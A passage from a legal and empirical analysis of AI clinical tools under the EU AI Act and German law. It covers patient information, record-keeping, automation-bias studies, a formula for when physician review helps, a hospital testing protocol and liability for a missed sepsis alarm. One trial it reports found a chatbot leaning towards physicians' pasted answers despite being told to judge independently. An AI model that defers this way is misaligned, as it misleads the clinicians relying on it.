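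Medical guidelines will probably be the first clear sign that an AI tool has become standard. The ethics commission asks medical societies to cover such tools in their guidelines, and under the 2025 statement, physicians should keep up with the tools that meet the standard in their field. A guideline recommending a particular kind of sepsis tool would not bind a court, but a hospital without one would have to explain why it had none.

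If the standard of care one day requires hospitals to screen patients with AI, physicians will have to take its alarms into account but will not have to follow them. They will still have to examine the patient before starting treatment.

### When the power to override becomes a duty

Article 14 of the AI Act gives the physician the ability to override an AI system's output, and German law requires the physician to do so when a careful specialist would not follow it. In the third case, the physician had to disregard the alarm if the man was plainly well. In the second, the physician was allowed to override the output only after an examination. The manufacturer can comply fully with Article 14 in both cases.

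The AI Act nevertheless affects what German courts can expect of physicians. If the instructions for use state that the tool finds only 60% of sepsis cases in patients over 80, a physician who treats the absence of an alarm as reassurance for an 85-year-old can hardly argue that the risk of a missed case could not have been known. Conversely, if the screen presents a fourteen-hour-old lactate value as current and the physician has no reason to doubt it, the poor design counts in the physician's favour. It may not excuse a physician who could have seen the correct time in the patient's record.

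A hospital cannot remove the choice by internal rule. If its management required antibiotics after every alarm, 98 of the 114 patients in the example would receive them without having sepsis. Such a rule would also deprive the overseers of the authority that Article 26(2) will require them to have. Under section 2(4) of the model professional code, physicians may not take instructions from non-physicians on medical decisions. A senior physician can issue treatment protocols, but the physician at the bedside must depart from a protocol that would clearly harm the patient. The hospital may, however, require a physician to see every patient with an alarm within 30 minutes. This leaves the decision to the physician and makes it more likely that they examine the patient before overriding the recommendation.

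## Informing the patient and recording the decision

After examining the man with the sepsis alarm and deciding against antibiotics, the physician has to explain the decision to him and record it. The Civil Code has expressly required both since 2013. It does not mention AI, so whether the physician must also tell him about the alarm depends on how the alarm affected his treatment.

### When the use of AI matters for consent

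Section 630c(2) BGB requires an explanation of the diagnosis, the likely course of the illness and the treatment. Section 630d requires consent before any medical measure. Consent is valid only if the patient has first been informed of the matters listed in section 630e, including the measure's nature, risks, urgency and chances of success. According to Eichelberger, patients need to know "im Großen und Ganzen" (broadly) what they are agreeing to. Psychotherapeutenkammer Berlin's *Informationen zum Patientenrechtegesetz* (2013), a guide for psychotherapists, likewise stresses that the law does not require information about inessential details.

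Patients consent to a measure, such as a course of antibiotics. A 2026 paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, which criticises the present rules as too weak on transparency, notes that section 630e does not cover matters such as staffing. Software that runs in the background is similar, just as clinicians do not tell patients which machine measured their potassium. The use of AI becomes material when it changes something a patient would reasonably weigh, which can happen in four ways.

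Eichelberger holds that if the tool is a new method, the physician must clearly tell the patient so and explain that there may be unknown risks, so that the patient can choose between the promised benefits and conventional treatment with known risks. If an unknown risk later occurs, the earlier information was not faulty, but the physician must then tell the patient about that risk.

An established tool can also add its own risk. If software steers a biopsy needle and may locate a blood vessel incorrectly, that risk is part of the procedure.

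Under Section 630e(1), the physician must mention alternatives, including those without AI, only if several methods are equally indicated and usual but differ substantially in their burdens, risks or chances of success. For example, some software estimates from a CT scan whether a narrowed coronary artery restricts blood flow, which can spare the patient a catheter examination. If both methods are usual and suitable, the physician should tell the patient about both. The patient has no comparable choice when a radiologist can read an X-ray with or without a program that marks possible findings.

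Finally, the tool may largely determine the result. In the 2026 talk cited earlier, van Hövell says that physicians must inform patients when algorithms significantly support key decisions or diagnoses. Section 630e does not contain this test, but it requires physicians to explain the chances of success, which depend on a correct diagnosis. A general practitioner who recommends removing a mole mainly because an app gave it a high score should say so, because the patient may prefer to see a dermatologist first.

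None of the four applies to the sepsis alarm if the tool is established and the physician reached an independent judgment at the bedside. The law therefore probably does not require the physician to mention it. Eichelberger considers this question open and advises physicians to disclose AI use for now, even when it adds no risk, because patients may expect conventional treatment and many may distrust AI. The main argument draws on a rule in the model professional code that patients must know what is special about remote treatment. The comparison with remote treatment suits a chatbot better than an alarm that brings a physician to the bedside.

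The advice is still sensible, because disclosure takes one sentence and omitting it carries a legal risk. A physician who failed to make a required disclosure of AI use can argue that the patient would have consented anyway. Eichelberger expects this defence to fail regularly, because the patient could plausibly have hesitated out of fear of an "autonomous machine".

Van Hövell argues that if AI support becomes part of the specialist standard, a physician who cannot offer it must tell the patient and either obtain consent to treatment under the older standard or, where necessary, refer the patient elsewhere.

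### How to inform the patient

Patients must receive the information in a conversation. In November 2024 the Federal Court of Justice confirmed that written information alone is not enough, because patients must be able to ask questions, as ZWP online's *Aufklärung vor dem Eingriff muss mündlich erfolgen* reports. The physician does not have to describe the risks in exact medical terms. *The AI Act* (2025), a commentary in a radiology journal, mentions hospitals that tell patients about AI through posters or their websites. These provide useful general information but cannot replace the conversation when AI use is material to consent. A chatbot cannot hold the conversation either, because Section 630e requires the treating party or a person with the necessary training to do so, and Eichelberger points out that AI is not a person.

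In an emergency, the physician treats the patient before explaining the treatment. For example, if a patient in septic shock is too confused to consent and no representative can decide in time, the physician acts on the patient's presumed wishes.

Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, suggests telling patients what the system recommends, how certain it is in practical terms, where it is weak and what the alternatives are. The physician could tell the man recovering from bowel surgery that a program had raised a sepsis alarm, that about six in seven such alarms are false, and that pain seems the more likely cause. The physician could add that antibiotics remain an option and that a nurse will check him every hour. More technical detail would probably not help, since 22% to 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding or using health information, according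 to figures Ankolekar cites.

If the physician can recognise circumstances that suggest an error in treatment, Section 630c also requires them to inform the patient on request, or unprompted if this is necessary to avert a danger to health. A patient whose alarm nobody answered for three hours is therefore entitled to a truthful reply when they ask what happened. An error by the tool alone does not trigger this duty.

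### What EU law adds

The AI Act has two rules on informing people about decisions that involve high-risk AI. Neither covers the sepsis tool, because both apply only to systems listed in Annex III. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when such a system makes or assists in decisions about them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can also demand that the deployer explain the main elements of a decision based on the system's output and the AI's role in it. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

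Both rules apply only to systems listed in Annex III, which does not include the sepsis tool. Ankolekar overlooks this limit and treats the right to an explanation as covering high-risk medical AI in general. Kaltenbrunner says that neither rule applies to medical devices, but both cover emergency triage software. For other devices, Kaltenbrunner is right that duties to involve patients come mainly from medical law, and that the AI Act is unlikely to settle whether physicians must disclose AI use.

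Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI systems that communicate directly with people. Providers must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the rule covers only systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange. A chatbot that asks follow-up questions about a patient's history meets this condition, but a form that only collects answers does not. The sepsis tool works in the background, so the rule does not apply to it.

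The GDPR applies to all these tools when they process patient data. Articles 13 and 14 require the hospital to tell patients why it processes their data, who receives the data and how long the hospital keeps it. If the hospital makes automated decisions under Article 22, it must also give patients meaningful information about the logic involved and the consequences. Article 15 gives patients access to their data and to the same information on request.

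In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) what counts as "meaningful" information about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrets must submit the information it wants to protect to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

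In the earlier example from Ulm, where a nurse confirmed a triage proposal every ten seconds, the hospital would have to give such an explanation. The hospital could say that the program put a patient in the lowest group because of a pulse of 95, and that a pulse of 120 would have put the patient one group higher. The hospital therefore needs a contract requiring the manufacturer to supply this information.

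Ankolekar describes a paradox in which review by a physician or nurse protects the patient but can also weaken the patient's claim to an explanation, because the decision is no longer solely automated. For triage, Article 86 largely removes this problem. It applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, and AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, assumes that this refers to the GDPR. A patient in Ulm would rely on the GDPR, while a patient in Kiel, where a nurse actually reviewed each proposal, could rely on Article 86. A patient with a sepsis alarm has neither right and depends on the physician's explanation under section 630c.

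| Rule | When it applies | What the patient gets | Sepsis tool with real review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 630c BGB | During treatment | Explanation of diagnosis and treatment | Yes |
| Sections 630d and 630e BGB | Before a medical measure | Oral information on risks and certain alternatives | Yes, but about AI only if material |
| Article 26(11) AI Act | Annex III systems, such as triage | Notice that the hospital uses the system | No |
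| Article 86 AI Act | Harmful decision based on an Annex III system | Explanation on request | No |
| Article 50(1) AI Act | Direct exchange with an AI system | Notice that it is AI | No |
| Articles 13 and 14 GDPR | Processing of personal data | Purposes, recipients and storage; logic of automated decisions | Yes, but not the logic |
| Article 15 GDPR | On request | Copy of the data; logic of automated decisions | Yes, including stored scores, but not the logic |

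### Whether a patient can insist on treatment without AI

Patients can refuse any medical measure, including an operation with an AI-guided robot. They can also refuse to let software record a consultation, since secretly recording a private conversation is a crime in Germany. Article 22 of the GDPR protects them from most automated decisions that no human reviews.

Patients generally cannot demand a particular alternative to treatment that uses AI. If a hospital no longer offers an operation without a robot, it can refer patients elsewhere unless they need urgent care. If it still offers the operation without a robot, the physician should explain any disadvantages of that option and record the patient's choice.

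Patients have more difficulty refusing software that runs in the background, such as the sepsis tool, because it uses values that staff measure anyway. The hospital usually processes these values for treatment rather than on the basis of consent, so the patient has no consent to withdraw. The GDPR's right to object applies only to processing on certain legal bases. A public hospital that relies on its public task may have to consider an objection based on the patient's particular situation, but it can continue processing the data if it has compelling reasons. The Medical Assembly's demand for an assessment without AI would go further than these rights, but it is not law.

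### The patient record and the tool's logs

Section 630f BGB requires the treating party to keep a patient record close in time to the treatment. According to the Saxon chamber of physicians (Sächsische Landesärztekammer, 2024), the record must contain the measures and results that matter medically for present or future treatment, including findings, diagnoses, treatments, information given and consent. This duty already applies whichever tools the treating party uses, including AI.

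The logs required by Article 12 of the AI Act must help to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The article prescribes detailed contents, such as who verified a result, only for remote biometric identification. A sepsis tool's log could therefore comply without containing the physician's name or the reason for an override. The logging requirements start on the same dates as the oversight duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

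The retention periods also differ. The hospital must keep the patient record for ten years after treatment ends. Under Article 26(6), it must keep logs under its control for a period suited to the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The manufacturer has the same duty under Article 19 for logs under its control, for instance when the tool runs on its servers. It must also keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to Osborne Clarke's text of Article 18.

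Suppose the tool raises an alarm in March 2030 and the patient leaves hospital that month. The hospital must keep the record until March 2040, but the log may be gone by October 2030. A patient who sues in 2031 could find the entry "alarm noted, no action" but no data to explain it. Hospitals should therefore copy the important data into the record when the alarm occurs and secure contractual access to logs on the manufacturer's servers.

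The AI system's output belongs in the patient record if it led to a measure or if a physician decided against acting on it, because it is then a result that matters for treatment. The absence of an alarm normally needs no entry, just as routine checks generally need none according to the Ärztekammer Bremen. However, the absence of an alarm does need to be recorded if a physician relied on it, for example to send a patient home.

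The record should also give the reason for an override, because the physician on the next shift must know whether somebody examined the patient or merely closed the alarm. It is less clear whether the record needs to include the tool's version, since the version rarely affects further treatment and section 630f does not mention it. The hospital could instead keep a dated list of versions and thresholds for each ward, but it is safer for the software to add both to the entry automatically.

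Section 630g BGB lets patients inspect their complete record unless substantial therapeutic reasons or other people's rights prevent it. In 2023, the Court of Justice held in a German dental case (C-307/22) that the GDPR entitles patients to a free first copy, even if they want it for a lawsuit.

### A model entry for an overridden alarm

In the earlier case, the physician withheld antibiotics at night and the man's blood pressure fell at five. The entry below uses invented details. The last column shows what an expert could not establish later if no document contained the item.

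| Item | Entry | What the expert could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Alarm 02:04, examination 02:20 | Whether the physician came promptly |
| Output | "Possible sepsis", mainly because of pulse and temperature | What the tool told the physician |
| Version and setting | Version 3.2, middle threshold | How often such an alarm is right, and whether a later known fault affected it |
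| Input data | Pulse 115 and temperature 38.3 °C at 01:55; last lactate from 18:10 | Whether the alarm used current values |
| Own findings | Alert, hands warm, blood pressure 130/75, new lactate normal at 02:25 | Whether a careful specialist could have waited |
| Reason for override | Pain more likely, 22:00 painkiller missed; temperature may follow surgery | Whether the physician looked for another cause |
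| Decision and plan | No antibiotics for now; painkiller given; hourly checks; call me if he is confused or systolic pressure is below 100 | Whether the physician allowed for being wrong |
| Information | Patient told of alarm, findings and plan; he agrees | What the patient knew |
| Author | Dr Keller, physician on duty, 02:40 | Who decided, and whether the entry predates the fall in blood pressure |

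The software can fill in the alarm time, output, version and input data, so the physician has to write only the rest. If this takes two minutes per alarm, recording the 70 correct and 2 wrong overrides in the earlier example would take 2 hours and 24 minutes a year on one ward. Choosing "other cause" from a menu would be quicker, but the expert and the next physician would not know which cause was meant or which findings supported it.

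The physician may correct or add to the entry later. According to KVWL, the association of statutory health insurance physicians in Westphalia-Lippe, the physician must keep the original text recognisable and date the change, in electronic records too. For this patient, the software should also show the time, because an addition at 05:30 that his hands had been warm at 02:20 is much less convincing than the same words written at 02:40. However, courts initially believe a proper record, according to the insurer HDI (2025).

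## Testing whether oversight catches errors

An expert can use a good patient record to judge a single overridden alarm afterwards, but the hospital cannot learn from it how often its physicians notice that the tool is wrong. Oversight under both EU and German law depends on physicians noticing such errors. Researchers have studied whether they do mainly by giving clinicians AI advice, some of it wrong, and counting how many follow the wrong advice.

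### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among moderately experienced radiologists the share fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and among inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%.

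The study used no real AI, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital should accept from a certified tool. It also compared images with correct suggestions to images with wrong ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images unaided.

In a British experiment (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026, *Automation bias in action*), ten breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI program. For the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often when using the program.

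In 14 healthy cases, the program marked something harmless as suspicious. Readers' specificity on these cases improved from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the team concluded that readers may dismiss false marks and that manufacturers should above all reduce the number of cancers their programs miss. The study was a small pilot, the program was wrong in almost half of the chosen cases, and all readers did the AI round second. Still, the result raises concern about the cases that the sepsis tool misses.

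Less experienced readers also have trouble with false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Hospitals often leave the night shift to junior physicians, who may be the least able to reject a false alarm.

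*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested how errors in a chatbot's written advice affect physicians' diagnoses. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked on six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and gave the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.3% and 76.1% for the other group. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

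All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial therefore shows that physicians can follow wrong advice even after far more training than most hospitals are likely to offer under Article 4 of the AI Act. It had no untrained group, so it could not test whether the course helped.

### Physicians alone, AI alone and both together

A tool that misleads physicians in some cases may still help them overall. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this at the German Cancer Research Center in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They used CORA, a program that answers dermatological questions and cites its sources. For each of 16 questions, 46 physicians gave an answer, saw CORA's answer and citations, and could then change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They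 corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

In the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, citations had a large effect. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions when no citation seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. Checking sources is part of oversight, but an irrelevant or misread source can make a wrong answer more convincing.

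*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared all three arrangements in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians with conventional resources scored 75% on difficult diagnostic cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it after giving their own scored 82%. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the physicians who used it.

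Physicians can also give good advice too little weight. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 US generalists cases that other physicians had sent to specialists for advice. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their treatment plans, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out appropriate steps that the AI had suggested. Adding all of its suggestions to their own plans would have produced better results than either they or the AI achieved. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which AI assistance brought no improvement on average, because they too gave its advice too little weight. The program had outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy.

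*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 studies. AI generally helped clinicians, but clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

For German law, the comparison with physicians working alone matters most, because the specialist standard is a standard of human care. Most of these trials support using the tools on that basis. They provide much weaker evidence that a physician's review makes a good tool safer.

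### Whether physicians lose their skills

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues supports the fear that physicians will lose the skills they need to correct a tool. According to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, but still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after. Physicians found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 19 physicians had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

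The study was observational, and the patients before and after differed in sex and in how many were sedated. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but Zhou suspects that others remained. The study also did not report how long the physicians spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among inexperienced physicians, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The final rate was not significantly different from the rate before AI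 once the team had adjusted for differences between patients. Among experienced physicians, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after.

The Norwegian study is larger and its comparison was planned in advance, so it deserves more weight. But its margin of error for experienced physicians allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, close to the Polish result. A hospital should check whether staff are losing skill, especially if it relies on them to find sepsis when the tool is off.

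### When review worked

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial of a program for lung pathology, in which pathologists made 5,264 observations with AI assistance. The displayed AI answer was wrong in 120 of them. Accuracy got worse with AI in only 32 observations, and only 12 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes another study, in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while laypeople's fell by about 21%.

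The program was wrong in about 2% of observations, which probably helped the pathologists because there were few errors to adopt. Having the tissue in front of them probably helped too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. A pathologist can check a program's classification by looking at the cells, which is much easier than checking a bare risk score. The aneurysm study showed that experience also matters, but the British mammography readers, though experienced, still missed more of the cancers that the program had missed.

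### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

The most obvious countermeasure is to hide the AI's output until the physician has made a first judgement. According to *AI Watchdog*, this reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in simple one-off decisions. However, three measures of this type failed in an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence in psychiatric patients. Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference between physicians who saw the AI's output first and those who made their own judgement first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's output first did 8.9 percentage points better. In the CORA study, every physician answered first, but they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

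If the physician answers first, that answer can also influence the AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the physicians pasted their own answers into the chatbot together with the case. The chatbot was instructed to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that it leaned towards what the physician had written. A hospital that wants a second opinion from a chatbot should therefore not show it the physician's answer.

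Showing clinicians how uncertain the AI is has had mixed results. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), clinicians working on breast cancer cases agreed with the AI less often and took more time when it displayed low confidence. High confidence slightly reduced their performance, probably because they relied too much on a system that was right about 80% of the time. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts saw uncertainty scores while classifying blood cells and still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Uncertainty scores help least when the model is wrong but has high confidence.

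Pictures that highlight what influenced the AI have a weaker record. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them such pictures did not remove the effect.

A warning tied to the individual case looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI, who worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy in tests, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, both derived from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy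 figure from that of the traffic light. The method also depends on the other models detecting the error, and a green light on a wrong answer could have the same effect as a supportive citation had in the CORA study.

Training with planted errors, in which staff practise on wrong outputs and then learn what they missed, could plausibly help, but there is less evidence for it. The trials described here planted errors to measure how physicians respond, not to teach them. A hospital that adopts such training should therefore test whether it works.

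### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can correct a wrong output or spoil a correct one. Let e be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The share of errors left after review is then:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose, for illustration, that e is 5%, c is 40% and w is 3%. Of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong. The reviewer catches 20 of these and leaves 30. The reviewer also changes 3% of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 28.5 errors. The total is 58.5 errors, or 5.85%, so review has made the results worse.

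Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer catches more than he or she adds, which means that ec must be greater than (1 − e)w. Solved for the catch rate, the condition is:

c > w(1 − e)/e

In the example, the reviewer would have to catch more than 57% of the errors. In the next table, which is also illustrative, w stays at 3% and only the tool's error rate changes.

| Tool's error rate | Catch rate above which review pays |
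|---|---|
| 20% | 12% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 2% | Not achievable |

The more accurate a tool is, the harder it is for human review to improve on its results. If 2% of a tool's outputs are wrong, even a reviewer who corrected every error would have to wrongly change fewer than about 2% of the correct outputs to reduce the total number of errors.

The counts that Chanda and colleagues published allow the same calculation with real data. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so c was 34%. When CORA was right, they ended with a wrong answer in 67 of 644 decisions, so w was about 10%. In total, the physicians made 128 errors with CORA, or 17.4%. To match CORA alone, they would have had to catch 73% of its errors. But they had made 215 errors before they saw its answers, so patients would still have been better off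 with physicians who used CORA than with physicians alone.

The formula counts every error equally, but medical errors often differ in how much harm they do. If missing one of the tool's errors does twice as much harm as wrongly changing a correct output, the required catch rate halves from 57% to 28.5%, and a reviewer who catches 40% of the tool's errors reduces harm overall. A hospital should decide how to weight the errors before it sees the results.

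Reviewing the sepsis tool's alarms in the earlier example is clearly worthwhile. It reduces errors from 102 to 34 per 1,000 patients, but the remaining errors still include all 4 cases the tool missed.

In practice, the same physician's c varies. Wu and colleagues point out that people can be more likely to accept a tool's remaining errors when its accuracy is high. Trials in which a third or half of the advice is wrong may therefore overstate the share of errors staff would catch on an ordinary ward, where errors are rarer and attention flags. The catch rate also depends on whether the physician and the tool fail on the same patients. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader adds safety only if it does not make the same mistakes for the same reasons. Some cases are hard for everyone. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment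 Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI advice chose the optimal treatment in only 47.1% of 225 decisions on complex sepsis cases.

The illustrative catch rate of 40% is not unusually low. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites one study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors, and another in which clinicians who had the source document found about half of the omissions.

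### A test that a hospital can run

The hospital first needs to measure the tool's error rate on its own patients. It can run the tool for a few months with the output hidden from the wards, then compare that output with the final diagnoses.

The second step is a reading test with past cases. The hospital should include the tool's real errors from the hidden run, both false alarms and missed cases, because invented errors may be easier to spot. Suppose 20 physicians each judge 30 cases, including 10 that the tool got wrong. Each physician judges every case once with the tool's output and once without it, at least six weeks apart. Half start with the output to avoid the weakness of the British study, in which everyone used AI in the second round. The test should include night staff and allow no more time per case than they have at night.

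The invented results below show how to read such a test.

| | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the tool was wrong | 30% | 55% |
| Cases in which the tool was right | 8% | 2% |

Physicians using the tool caught 45% of its errors and wrongly overrode 2% of its correct outputs. Because a third of the test cases contained tool errors, the hospital has to weight the rows by the error rate from the hidden run rather than simply average the columns. If that rate was 5%, physicians working alone are wrong in 9.1% of cases, the tool alone in 5%, and physicians with the tool in 4.65%.

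The hospital would learn that the tool helps overall but nearly doubles the errors in the cases it gets wrong. It still could not be certain that review improves on the tool alone. The 45% comes from 200 judgements and has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The 2% comes from 400 judgements, and the true figure could be above 3%, in which case physicians would have to catch more than 57% of the tool's errors for review to improve on it. The uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest because one physician's judgements tend to resemble each other. For a firm answer, the hospital needs more cases, particularly ones the tool got right, or it can pool its results with other hospitals.

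After introduction, the hospital can no longer compare every case with and without the tool. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, and counting changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. On the sepsis ward, an initial decision before every alarm would take too long, but the hospital could ask for one in a random sample. It could do the following every three months:

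- have a physician who sees neither the output nor the first physician's decision reassess a random sample of patients, with and without alarms;
- estimate e, c and w again, separately for false alarms and missed cases;
- compare day and night shifts, and experienced and junior staff as groups, so that no individual's performance is on display.

The physicians should repeat part of the reading test once a year and after any update that changes the alarms. The half they do without the tool shows whether their own skills have declined. Planted errors should appear only in this test or in a training copy of the software, because a false entry in the live list could lead to treatment.

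If the catch rate is too low, the hospital still cannot take the physician out of the diagnosis. It can give reviewers more time, have a senior colleague confirm the cases that juniors handle badly, choose a different threshold within the permitted range, or restrict the tool to patients for whom it works well. If none of this helps and physicians do better without the tool, the hospital should stop using it.

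### What the law requires to be measured

The AI Act requires measurements mainly from the manufacturer. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the manufacturer has defined in advance, and Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the tool's accuracy. Neither article mentions a catch rate. The MDCG says manufacturers must validate human oversight as well as accuracy, which comes closest to requiring figures for c and w, but this is guidance. A hospital can ask for these figures before it buys a tool, and a manufacturer that relies on physicians to catch errors should be able to supply them.

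The MDR requires clinical evidence that a device delivers its intended benefit. For decision support, that benefit normally depends on what the physician does with the output, which is a good reason to test the physician and the software together. A manufacturer may still argue that accurate information is itself the benefit and test only the software. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* supports the joint test, arguing that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians working alone, and that this comparison fits the rules on human oversight. This is a sensible reading of Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires oversight to be effective but does not prescribe a joint test.

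Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the tool's operation according to the instructions. It does not require a reading test before the tool is introduced or a check on how many errors the overseers catch. But if the hospital's own figures show that staff miss most of the tool's errors, the hospital can hardly claim that it has given them the necessary competence and support. The Civil Code does not prescribe metrics either, so a court would have to decide whether a careful hospital would have tested its staff with the tool.

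Neither EU nor German law specifies which comparison determines whether oversight is good enough. In the CORA study, physicians with the program did better than physicians alone, so the oversight was a success by that comparison. But they made 36 more errors than the program alone in 736 decisions.

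## Who is liable when oversight fails

Even physicians who review a tool's output carefully miss some of its errors, and some of those errors injure patients. Suppose that in March 2029 a 72-year-old woman is recovering from gallbladder surgery in a private hospital that bought a new sepsis tool in October 2028. At one in the morning she is shivering and confused, and the nurse phones the physician on duty. The physician opens the tool in the duty room, sees a green tick and "low risk" beside her name, and tells the nurse to wait for the morning round. At six she is in septic shock. She survives, but surgeons amputate her left lower leg.

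The output was wrong because an update in February had made the software treat missing lactate values as normal. The manufacturer had noticed this and emailed the hospital a warning, but nobody forwarded it to the wards. The woman puts her loss at €500,000 and is considering suing the physician, the hospital and the manufacturer.

### What the patient has to prove

The patient's claim against the hospital rests on the treatment contract. Section 280 BGB grants damages for breach of contract, and under section 278 the hospital is liable for the fault of the people it uses to perform the contract, including the physician on duty. The physician has no contract with the patient but is liable under section 823(1), the general tort rule, for negligently injuring her health.

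The hospital is also liable in tort for its own poor organisation. Section 831 lets it avoid tort liability for its employees' mistakes by proving that it chose and supervised them carefully. That defence does not work against the contract claim, so patients usually rely on both contract and tort.

She first requests her record, and her statutory insurer can get her a free medical opinion. In court she has to prove that there was an error in treatment, that she was injured, and that the error caused the injury. The error is the easiest of these to prove here, because a careful specialist would have examined a shivering and confused patient after an operation, whatever the screen showed.

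Causation is harder to prove. Suppose the court's expert estimates a 60% chance that antibiotics at one o'clock would have saved the leg. German judges must be convinced firmly enough to silence reasonable doubt, and 60% falls well short. They also do not award 60% of the loss, so she would get nothing for the leg unless the law eases her burden of proof. The standard of proof is lower for the financial consequences of a proven injury, such as lost earnings, which the court may estimate.

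### When section 630h shifts the burden of proof

Section 630h BGB contains several presumptions in the patient's favour. Parliament took them from case law in 2013, and courts apply the same rules to tort claims.

| Situation | What the court presumes | In the woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| A risk that the hospital could fully control has caused an injury | An error in treatment | Disputed for AI outputs |
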